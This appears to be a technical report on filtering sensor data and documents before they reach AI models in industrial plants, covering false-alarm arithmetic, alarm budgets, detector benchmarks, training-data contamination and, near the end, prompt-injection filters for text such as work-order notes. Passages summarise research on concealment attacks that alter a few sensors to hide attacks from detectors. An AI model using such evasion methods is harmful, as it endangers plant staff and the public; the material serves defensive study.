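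The false-positive rate is the share of harmless readings that a filter flags. A filter's precision depends on this rate, on its recall and on the base rate, meaning how common attacks or faults are among all readings. If a filter checks N readings with base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F, it flags N × b × R readings correctly and N × (1 − b) × F wrongly. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and gives:

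precision = bR ÷ [bR + (1 − b)F]

The tank's level sensor reports once a second, or 86,400 times a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the filter flags about 86 harmless readings a day, or about 31,500 a year. If an attacker falsifies the level for one hour a year and the filter's recall is 90 per cent, the filter flags 3,240 of the 3,600 falsified readings. Only about 9 per cent of the readings it flags in the year are therefore falsified.

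The same filter would look far better on test data. Attacks make up about 12 per cent of the readings in one common benchmark, so about 99 per cent of the filter's flags would mark real attacks.

| Share of readings that are attacks or faults | Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% (one hour a year) | 9% | 51% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 12% | 99% | 99.9% |

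*Recall is 90 per cent throughout.*

The 1 per cent row might describe a sensor that gives faulty readings for three or four days a year. A filter can therefore detect faults well and attacks poorly at the same threshold. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because with one hour of attack a year, a filter that passed everything would classify about 99.99 per cent of readings correctly.

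*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for intruders on computer systems. It uses the example of a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 makes a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real. Recall matters much less. If it falls from 100 to 70 per cent at the lower false-positive rate, the share of real alarms only drops from 67 to 58 per cent. Axelsson assumed these intrusion rates rather than measuring them, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks are rare.

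One hour of attack a year is probably too high an estimate for most plants. Waterfall Security Solutions, a cybersecurity vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, most industrial sites would go more than a year without one. If the tank's hour of attack came once in ten years, about 1 per cent of the flagged readings would come from an attack.

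### From flagged readings to alarms

Software usually merges neighbouring flagged readings into a single event that raises one alarm, so operators do not investigate readings one at a time. Merging changes the number of both false and real alarms.

If the tank's 86 false flags a day are scattered, they remain 86 separate alarms. If they come in runs of 30, perhaps because the level behaves oddly for half a minute whenever the pump starts, they become about three alarms a day, or 1,050 a year. The attack's 3,240 flagged readings also become one alarm. The operator has far fewer alarms, but only about one in 1,050 is real, compared with 9 per cent of the flagged readings.

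Recall also changes when it is measured by event rather than by reading. If the 10 per cent of readings that the filter misses are scattered through the attack, it flags the attack within seconds and event recall is close to 100 per cent. If it catches every reading in nine attacks and none in the tenth, event recall is 90 per cent.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several flags in a row before raising an alarm. If each false flag is independent of the others, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which would give the tank one false alarm about every 32 years. But false flags are rarely independent, because foam on the water or a pump start can disturb many readings in succession.

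How much waiting helps depends on what causes the flags. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems*, describe a temperature signal at a Chinese power plant that raised 105 alarms in one hour because noise kept pushing it over its limit. None of those alarms lasted longer than two readings, so requiring three consecutive readings over the limit would have removed them all. A longer disturbance would still raise an alarm. Some false positives are real events that the detector was not meant to find. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), a study at the French electricity company EDF, reports false positives on two dates with scheduled reactor shutdowns. A filter could recognise those only if it had access to the maintenance schedule. Another false positive came when high river flow and a spring tide made clogging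 likely, and staff may have prevented a real emergency shutdown that day.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

For any possible alarm, let p be the probability that it is real, Cm the cost of a missed attack and Cf the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs p × Cm on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × Cf. Raising it is cheaper when:

p > Cf ÷ (Cf + Cm)

The rule assumes that staff who receive a real alarm can prevent the harm.

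Suppose that a false alarm about the tank takes ten minutes of an operator's time, worth $20, and that an overflow costs $50,000. An alarm is then worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. Suppose also that there is one attack a year and that engineers can choose between two settings.

| Setting | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the attack | Cost of false alarms | Expected cost of a miss | Total |
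|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,095 (three a day) | 90% | $21,900 | $5,000 | $26,900 |
| Relaxed | 52 (one a week) | 60% | $1,040 | $20,000 | $21,040 |

The relaxed setting costs less, even though it misses four attacks in ten. The sensitive setting adds 1,043 false alarms a year and catches 0.3 more attacks on average, so only about 0.03 per cent of the added alarms are real, which is below the limit of 0.04 per cent. About 0.08 per cent of all the sensitive setting's alarms are real, which is above the limit, but the comparison should cover only the alarms it adds.

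The sensitive setting would be the better choice if an overflow cost more than about $70,000. With one attack every ten years, that threshold would be about $700,000.

A miss does less harm when a later safeguard can catch it. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) makes this point about product inspection. A second inspection can catch a defect that the first one missed, whereas a false positive may waste a good product immediately. If the product goes directly to customers, a miss can be much worse, as when a test overlooks dangerous bacteria in food. In the tank, the float switch is the later safeguard. While it works, a missed falsification may lead to a stopped pump rather than a flood.

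### How the filter's response changes the cost

The $20 in this example covers only an alert. The same false positive costs more, or causes a different kind of harm, if the filter acts on the data.

A single rejected reading has little effect when the level moves by a millimetre a second. If the filter rejects 30 readings in a row at every pump start, the effect is larger, because the model loses its input just when the flow changes.

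A substituted value can hide a real fault. Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 30 litres a second through a break that no meter measures. The true level falls by 2 millimetres a second, while the level calculated from the flow meters rises by 1 millimetre a second. The filter detects the mismatch and replaces the correct level reading with the calculated one. After a minute, the water in the tank has fallen by 12 centimetres, but the level sent to the pump model has risen by 6 centimetres.

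Fallback gives up whatever the AI model was saving. It may also add risk, because staff who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills, as CISA and its partner agencies warn. A shutdown stops production, and the plant must then restart. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) quotes a trade-journal editorial's estimate that 3 to 15 per cent of capacity is lost to poor control during incidents and transitions, such as start-ups.

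If each false alarm shut down the tank's process at a cost of $5,000, the sensitive setting would pay off only if an overflow cost more than about $17 million. It therefore makes sense to use different thresholds for different responses. A moderately unusual reading might justify an alert, but replacing the reading or triggering a shutdown should require much stronger evidence.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

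Process industries have published limits on alarms for decades. The best known are in ISA-18.2, a US standard, and *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the limits for one operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
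|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in 10 minutes, stable operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number of alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The average of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond.

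These limits are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them, according to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*. The limit for busy periods also has some experimental support. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) cites an analysis of video recordings of simulator training, in which operators needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute.

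At 86 separate alerts a day, the tank's level sensor would use up 60 per cent of an operator's daily allowance, and two such sensors would exceed it. A plant with 100 sensors might reserve a tenth of the allowance, or about 14 alarms a day, for the filter. To stay within that limit, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in 600,000 readings, assuming false flags are independent and each raises an alarm.

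Many operators already receive more alarms than the limits allow. Reising and Montgomery collected monthly data from 37 consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles met the target of less than one. Of the 37 consoles, 24 had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. Conditions at other consoles were probably worse, since companies had data more readily available from their better ones.

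Wang and colleagues report an earlier survey of 15 plants, which averaged between 2 and 33 alarms per ten minutes during normal operation and peaked at between 72 and 625 during upsets. Most of these figures do not account for how many operators shared the alarms, so they overstate the load on each person. One unit of the Chinese power plant averaged 119 alarms per ten minutes over a month.

The guidance from CISA and its partners raises similar concerns about AI, warning that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and that they distract operators and may lead to further mistakes. Plant owners should know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. In the guidance's fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, one requirement is that erroneous alarms are "rare"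 and come with enough context for staff to act on them. The guidance does not put a number on "rare", so each plant has to work one out from its own alarm load.

### False alarms in working plants

Few published studies report how many false alarms a detector raises each day in a working plant. One exception is a two-year trial of a contamination warning system at Cincinnati's water utility. The software checked 69 streams of water-quality data from 15 monitoring stations, and control-room operators watched for alerts around the clock, according to EPA's *Evaluation of the Water Quality Monitoring Component* (2015). *Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* reports that the system produced about one alert a day that needed investigation in the last six months of the trial. The utility found this acceptable, and staff investigated nearly all the alerts. Even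 if every alert came from the water-quality data, that is only about one per stream every ten weeks.

Cincinnati's system monitored the water for changes and did not protect an AI model from falsified readings. It still shows that a utility can reach a workable alert rate, though reducing invalid alerts was one of the trial's main design aims.

EDF limits the number of alerts directly. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the company's daily electricity production forecasts, ranks them by how unusual they are and e-mails only the top cases to experts. This keeps the workload predictable, but on a day with many real problems, some may fall below the cut-off. A daily list is also too slow for a tank that could overflow within minutes.

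In interviews for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), five participants complained about false positives from a commercial monitoring product, and three of them had started ignoring its e-mailed alerts.

Published comparisons can help engineers choose a detector, but engineers need data from their own plant to estimate how many attacks it will catch at a tolerable alarm rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real plant that uses liquid sodium, allowing each a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors caught every case of six of the seven simulated attacks at the second of four severity levels. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real plant's data, and neural networks did worst. Even so, detectors that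 ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other.

### When a missed attack would be very costly

The threshold rule allows a sensitive filter if the costs justify it, since one missed attack could cost more than thousands of false alarms. At the tank, an overflow that cost $500,000 would justify three false alarms a day, given one attack a year. Alarm designers often reason the same way. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) note in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* that current alarm systems tend to allow too many false positives in order to avoid misses, which leads to fatigue and a heavy workload.

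The argument's weakness is that it relies on staff treating the thousandth alarm as seriously as the first. Suppose staff properly investigate half the alarms from the tank's sensitive setting and 95 per cent of those from the relaxed one. The sensitive setting detects 90 per cent of attacks, but staff act on only 45 per cent of attacks, compared with 57 per cent under the relaxed setting. The sensitive setting stops more attacks only if staff investigate at least 64 per cent of its alarms.

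Nobody appears to have measured such percentages for input filters, but accidents show that the problem is real. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms in less than 11 minutes, according to Wang and colleagues. The Energy Institute describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day.

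Automatic responses do not depend on anyone's attention, but their false alarms are more disruptive. A plant can instead reduce the harm a missed attack could do. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* records that, after the Texaco explosion, the UK's Health and Safety Executive recommended that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm". For the tank, this means keeping the float switch independent of the filter and testing it regularly. Engineers can then set the filter's alert threshold so that operators can manage the alerts, and can review the weaker flags themselves once a day.

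## Experiments on recorded plant data: how well sensor detectors work

Most published evidence on sensor detectors comes from a few recordings of small test plants whose owners attacked them on purpose. The owners know when each attack began and ended, so researchers can run the recording through a detector and count the attack readings it flags. Good recent detectors flag 70 to 85 per cent of attack readings on the most widely used recording and about half on a harder one. Performance can drop sharply when normal operation changes, when attack data gets into the training set, or when the attacker knows how the detector works. The figures also depend on how researchers choose the threshold and count detections.

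### The recordings

The most widely used recording comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a test plant in Singapore that cleans water in six stages. It covers 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves, over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*). Another common recording comes from Water Distribution (WADI), a plant connected to SWaT in which water flows through reservoir tanks to consumer tanks. A third, HAI, was recorded on boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment linked to a simulation of power generation. The version used in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 attacks.

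| Recording | Variables | Normal operation | Share of test readings under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | About 12% |
| WADI | 112–127 | 14 days | 5–9% |
| HAI | 79–86 | About 10 days | 2–4% |

The ranges arise because researchers use different versions of the data and prepare it differently. *Position* (2024), for example, lists one version of WADI with 127 variables and 9.45 per cent attack readings, and another with 112 variables and 5.31 per cent. Two results reported for WADI may therefore come from different data.

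Researchers also use BATADAL, which contains hourly readings from a simulated water network under attack, and NoBOOM, a collection of recordings from chemical processes that contain process faults rather than attacks.

Some attacks in these recordings involve no false sensor readings. Woo and colleagues analyse a SWaT attack in which the attacker forces open a valve that should be closed, a tank overflows, and the level sensor responds to a real rise in the water. Lee and colleagues analyse another in which the attacker raises the reported value of a water-quality sensor above the true one. An alarm would be correct in both cases, but an input filter that rejected the level reading in the first would hide a real overflow from the AI model. A detector's score on these recordings therefore measures how well it detects attacks, which is only part of what a filter needs to do.

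### Training, calibration and scoring

Researchers usually train the detector on the attack-free days to predict or reconstruct normal readings. They then choose a threshold for the error above which the detector flags a reading. One way is to run the detector on normal readings and set the threshold so that it flags only a small share of them, often 1 per cent. Finally, they run the detector on the days with attacks and compare its flags with the recorded attack times.

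The most common summary of the result is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A filter with a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent has an F1 of 0.82. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Like precision, it tends to be higher when attacks make up more of the data.

### Point adjustment

For years, many researchers applied a correction called point adjustment before calculating F1. If the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as detected.

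For example, suppose a day of readings from the tank contains three one-hour attacks, which make up 10,800 of its 86,400 readings. A useless detector flags one reading in a thousand at random. It flags about 11 attack readings and 76 normal ones, so its F1 is 0.002. But each attack lasts 3,600 readings, so the detector has a 97 per cent chance of flagging at least one reading in any given attack. If it flags at least one in all three, point adjustment counts all 10,800 attack readings as detected, while the number of false positives stays at 76. Precision rises to 99 per cent, recall to 100 per cent, and F1 to 0.996.

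Real recordings give similar results. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI by flagging only 0.17 per cent of the readings. The random scores beat the best real detector in the study on both SWaT and WADI.

Point adjustment counts a whole event as detected if the detector flags any reading in it, but counts false positives one reading at a time. This favours detectors that flag at random. It also ignores delay, so a detector that first reacts in the last second of an hour-long attack gets full credit, although the tank may have overflowed long before. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the practice with the reasonable argument that operators care whether the detector caught an event, not how many readings it flagged.

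One alternative is to credit the whole attack only if the detector flags more than a set percentage of the readings during the attack. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports this stricter score alongside the ordinary and adjusted ones. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested several alternatives on six other collections of time series. With a single run, random scores rarely came close to a real detector on any of them. When Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, some of the alternatives became easy to inflate, in one case after only three attempts. The stricter form of point adjustment and the measures based on precision and recall remained hard to inflate.

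### When normal operation changes

Shi and colleagues took the saved residuals of five published detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, giving fifteen detector-recording pairs. GDN and FuSAGNet forecast each variable using a learned graph of related variables, and FuSAGNet also reconstructs the readings. TranAD reconstructs the readings with a transformer, the type of neural network used in most LLMs. NSIBF combines a neural network with a filter that keeps correcting its estimate of the plant's state, and GeCo derives models of the process from normal data. The researchers combined each detector's residuals into a single score based on the Mahalanobis distance and did not use point adjustment.

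Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on normal training data. If normal operation had stayed the same, about 1 per cent of the normal test readings would have exceeded it. On SWaT, the actual share was between 78.3 and 80.3 per cent for four of the detectors and 1.3 per cent for GeCo.

The four detectors also flagged 93 to 95 per cent of the attack readings, but only because they flagged most readings of any kind. Attacks made up 12 per cent of the data, so only about one flag in seven was correct. GeCo flagged 69 per cent of the attack readings, and nearly nine in ten of its flags were correct. Even so, its false-positive rate of 1.3 per cent would produce about 1,100 false flags a day on a sensor that reports every second.

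The four failures occurred because the residuals changed during normal operation. GDN's typical score on normal SWaT readings climbed during the recording to about 10,000 times the expected level. On WADI its score rose in a single step, and on HAI it stayed close to its training level. The score squares each deviation, so a residual 100 times its usual size multiplies the score by 10,000. A residual can easily grow this much when the variable hardly moved during training. For example, if the tank's outlet pump ran at one speed throughout the training week, a harmless change of speed later could look like an extreme event.

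Shi and colleagues did not identify what changed in the plant. GeCo's score stayed low on the same recording, so the effect depends on the detector as well as the plant.

A detector with a badly placed threshold may still rank the readings well. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two attack readings score 3 and 8, and four normal readings score 1, 2, 4 and 5. The 8 is higher than all four normal scores, and the 3 is higher than two of them. That makes 6 of the 8 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

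NSIBF had an AUC of 0.836 on SWaT even though its threshold flagged 80 per cent of the normal readings. A plant that chose it for its AUC would still have had an unusable alarm. AUC was also one of the measures that Lyu could inflate, which took about ten random attempts.

### Refitting the definition of normal

Shi and colleagues tried two ways to repair the alarms without retraining the detectors. The simpler one changed only the threshold, setting it to the 99th percentile of scores from a recent 12-hour period. The other also recalculated the average and covariance of the residuals every hour from a similar period. To keep attacks out of these calculations, it normally skipped an update if more than a fifth of the previous hour's readings looked unusual.

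| Detector on SWaT | Original threshold | Recent threshold only | Recent threshold, average and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

*Each cell gives the share of attack readings flagged, followed by the share of normal readings flagged.*

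Moving the threshold was enough for NSIBF, but FuSAGNet needed the full update. Neither change made TranAD useful. GeCo needed neither change, and applying either one removed most of its recall.

On SWaT, the recent data can contain an attack, because one attack lasts about ten hours. The update uses a 12-hour period that ends an hour before the current reading, so by the end of that attack, nine of the 12 hours are attack data. The rule for skipping updates helps only if the attack makes enough readings look unusual. FuSAGNet's AUC was 0.709 with ordinary hourly updates and 0.920 with the rule. GeCo's AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518 with or without the rule.

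On WADI, where normal operation had also changed, updates raised GDN's AUC from 0.450 to 0.785, FuSAGNet's from 0.458 to 0.774, and TranAD's from 0.583 to 0.787. None of the five detectors improved on HAI, where the old definition of normal still fitted.

A plant therefore needs a way to decide when to update. Shi and colleagues calculated the typical score in each hour of the recording and took the median of these hourly scores. They recommended an update if the median was more than ten times the expected level, and no update if it was less than three times. This check can be done without knowing which readings are attacks. Seven of the fifteen pairs qualified for an update, which improved four of them and made three slightly worse. Updating would have made all eight other pairs worse.

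The average AUC over all fifteen pairs was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 when every detector was updated. Updating only the recommended pairs raised it to 0.809. Because the researchers had used the three GDN pairs to set the limits of three and ten, they also calculated the averages without those pairs. The results were 0.759 without updates, 0.747 with every detector updated and 0.805 with only the recommended pairs updated, so the advantage did not come from the three GDN pairs.

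These results are encouraging but do not yet give plants a usable rule. The check used the whole recording, including hours of data that a working plant would not have yet. It also did poorly on NoBOOM's short batch processes. Of the 17 recordings for which it recommended an update, results improved on five and worsened on eight.

In the same work, GDN's AUC on HAI was 0.89 overall but ranged from 0.25 to 0.999 for individual attacks. A detector chosen for its high overall AUC can therefore still rank some attacks as less anomalous than normal operation. A detector can also become better at predicting normal readings without becoming better at detecting attacks. The researchers modified GDN so that its squared prediction error on normal HAI data fell by 27 per cent. Its average precision, a measure of precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated the definition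 of normal for the modified version, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old definition.

### Attack readings in the training data

Training data can also contain attack readings from the start, for example because staff exported a week of data from the historian without knowing that an attack had occurred. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors with SWaT data. They added attack readings equal to 1, 3, 5 and 10 per cent of the normal training set, picked at random in one version and for their closeness to the average normal reading in another. In a third version, they added random noise to the same share of the normal readings instead of adding attacks. They chose every threshold using clean data.

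| Type of detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data (LOF, KNN, ABOD) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Neural network that reconstructs a sequence of readings (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Neural network that reconstructs single readings (autoencoder) | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Clusters of readings (CBLOF) | 0.75 | 0.18 |
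| Robust average and covariance (MCD) | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| One boundary around all the normal data (one-class SVM) | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| A few patterns that summarise the data (principal component analysis, or PCA) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Histograms of each variable (HBOS) | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Random splits of the data (isolation forest) | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The smallest amount, 1 per cent of randomly chosen attack readings, caused most of the drop in the best detectors' scores. The three neighbour-based detectors fell to between 0.31 and 0.40, and the sequence network fell to 0.44. In the worst conditions, each neighbour-based detector missed more than 70 per cent of the attack readings. Noise in the normal readings made little difference, although the researchers tested only one strength of noise.

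The way these detectors work explains the results. KNN, for instance, scored each reading by its distance from the fifth-nearest training reading. A handful of attack readings in the training set can give later readings from the same attack close neighbours, so they look normal. PCA summarises hundreds of thousands of readings in a few patterns, which 1 per cent of bad data hardly changes.

The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For all the detectors except the sequence network, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random into training and test sets, so an attack reading in the training set could have been recorded one second before one in the test set. In a real plant, the contaminated data would more often come from an earlier, different attack. On the other hand, they assumed that engineers can set the threshold using clean, labelled attack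 data, which most plants lack.

Contaminated training data did not lower the isolation forest's score, but the detector missed 42 per cent of attack readings even when trained on clean data, so stability alone is not enough to recommend it. PCA and the one-class SVM missed about 30 per cent, and contamination lowered their scores only slightly. If a plant's operators cannot confirm that its historical data is clean, these two may be a better choice than the detectors that score highest when trained on clean data.

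### Attackers who know about the detector

The attackers in SWaT, WADI and HAI did not adapt to the detectors that researchers now test on the recordings. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse detection becomes when the attacker also changes some sensor readings to hide the attack. On WADI, a detector's recall fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when the attacker altered readings from 4 of 82 sensors. An attacker who knew only the general type of detector could also hide attacks, and the same false readings also worked against other types of detector. The team showed on a real testbed that an attacker could produce the false readings fast enough to use them live.

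Replayed readings did much worse in these experiments. If the attacker controlled fewer than 95 per cent of the variables, a replay caused more alarms, because the recorded values no longer matched the live ones from the other sensors. This suggests that comparing many sensors offers some protection against a simple attacker with limited access. A more capable attacker may need to alter only a few sensors. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real SWaT attacks from another neural detector by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

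In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) assumed that the plant had fully protected one important sensor. The attacker could alter only five others, and tried to hide real anomalies at the protected sensor or cause false alarms there.

| Detector and recording | F1, no attacker | F1, random values in five sensors | F1, chosen values in five sensors |
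|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Random values caused more than half as much loss in GDN as values chosen by an attacker, so five badly broken sensors could do much of the same damage without an attack. TopoGDN, a later version of GDN, tolerated random values fairly well but not chosen ones. Protecting only the most important sensor did not protect the alarm for that sensor, because both detectors use readings from its neighbours to check it.

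The attacker in this experiment could see the other sensors' readings before sending their own, knew which sensors the detector linked, and could test inputs on the detector. A plant can make this harder by restricting access to the detector and its results, although someone who already controls part of the network might still manage it.

Defences that change the detector have had limited success. In *Baiting AI* (2026), adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data, improved neural detectors by at least 5 to 8 per cent. But defences that included it had a recall of only 0.49 against an attacker with a fixed strategy and 0.45 against one who adapted. A detector trained by reinforcement learning had a recall of 0.41 when used alone.

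Erba and colleagues point to authenticated sensor signals as a different type of defence. Their attack became weaker as the attacker controlled fewer sensors, and authentication would eventually prevent it at the level of the process, though it would somewhat hinder normal operation. The same false values could still enter through the historian or the computer that runs the detector, so staff have to protect the whole path from the sensor to the input filter.

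### Comparing recent high scores

Recent papers report F1 scores on SWaT that look much better than the results of Shi and colleagues. Lee and colleagues reached 0.823 on SWaT and 0.649 on WADI, the best averages among the 12 methods they compared. They gave their detector information from the plant's process diagrams, such as which sensors belong to the same stage. This seems useful, since plants usually have such diagrams. However, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. A new plant could not do this, because calculating F1 requires labelled attacks. Even with this advantage, the detector missed 28 per cent of the attack readings on SWaT and 43 per cent on WADI.

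Woo and colleagues reported scores of 0.892 on SWaT, 0.583 on WADI and 0.733 on HAI. Their detector learns how each sensor normally behaves under each combination of pump and valve settings. An LLM explains the alarms and decides cases where the detector has no matching example of normal operation. They scored windows of 30 readings and counted a window as an attack if any reading in it was part of an attack. They took some of the scores for competing methods from earlier papers, so differences in scoring may account for part of the gap between their detector and those methods.

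Kreso and colleagues set their threshold in a way that is closer to what a plant could do. They used attack-free data, aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and reached an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. Their precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 1 per cent of the normal test readings on SWaT, so the threshold still gave the intended rate on the test days. On the same recording, thresholds failed for four of Shi and colleagues' five detectors. GeCo's threshold also worked. Both GeCo and Kreso and colleagues' detector use fairly simple models of the process, but two cases are too few to show that this is why their thresholds worked.

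Kreso and colleagues also measured detection delay, which F1 does not measure. In a SWaT attack that manipulates a water level for more than eight minutes, their detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for TranAD and 112.5 seconds for USAD, another neural network. Until the alarm, an AI model that received the readings would have used false values.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same detector and recording.

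| F1 on SWaT | Woo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Kreso and colleagues | Ozbek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.23 | – | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| USAD | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | – |
| TranAD | – | 0.50 | 0.83 | – |

PCA, a decades-old method, ranges from nearly useless to almost as good as the newest detectors. Data preparation, settings and thresholds evidently matter more than the differences between most new methods. TranAD's results also vary widely. Its F1 of 0.50, which Lee and colleagues took from an earlier paper, has a standard deviation of 0.23, and Shi and colleagues found an AUC of 0.428 on SWaT, which is worse than random scoring. Engineers should therefore test PCA on their own plant's data before adopting a more complex detector.

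### What recordings leave out

In recorded data, the attacker cannot react to the detector. Blakely added artificial attacks to normal recordings, so the same type of attack can be tried on data from different plants. At the second of his four severity levels, the false values stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm could not catch them. But his simulated attacker did not adjust the values to evade a particular detector, and he notes that an attacker who did would be stronger.

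Results may also not carry over to a new plant. Hartung and colleagues, cited by Blakely, compared 30 methods on a simulated chemical process and two real pilot plants. Average scores on the real plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. SWaT and WADI use real equipment, but they are small research plants. Researchers also can't learn from a recording how operators would respond to the alarms, or whether they would still read them after a month.

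The largest gap is that none of these experiments passed the filtered readings to a second AI model and measured how its predictions or advice changed. Windmann and colleagues measured how much corrupted inputs harmed forecasts, but they did not put a filter in front of the models. Andersson and Dán measured what happened to a controller after their software switched off suspect sensors, but the controller ran a simulated cart.

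Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing recordings. They could give a forecasting model the readings from the attack days with and without a filter, and compare its errors. They would also have to run the filter on normal days, because its false positives might do more harm over a year than the attacks it stops. A recording is not enough to test a model that controls equipment. If the filter corrects a false level reading, the pump model may choose a different speed, which would change the real level, but the recorded level stays the same whatever the model does.

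## Experiments on filters for documents, logs and sensor data turned into text

A sensor filter can compare a reading with physical limits or a flow balance, but a text filter often has only the wording to judge whether someone wrote a passage to steer the AI model. The best current filters catch more than 90 per cent of the injections in standard tests. They do far worse against attackers who revise their wording after each failure, and they usually miss plausible false facts. Most of the evidence comes from web pages, business documents and server logs rather than plant documents.

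### How text filters work

Suppose the tank's assistant opens a work order for the fill pump. The order has fixed fields for the tank number and date, and a notes field where anyone with access to the maintenance system can type.

The filter that needs the least computation is a list of pattern rules. Software converts look-alike letters to standard ones, removes invisible characters, and then searches for listed phrases and formats, such as wording that tells a model to disregard its instructions. This takes almost no time, but it finds only what is on the list. It may also flag a security manual that discusses attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a rule set that caught only 3.5 per cent of the injections in its main test but flagged 23 per cent of a set of harmless texts about security and AI.

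A trained classifier is usually a small model that has learned from thousands of labelled texts. It gives each text a score, and the filter blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A classifier can recognise wording that is not listed in any rule, as long as the wording resembles its training examples.

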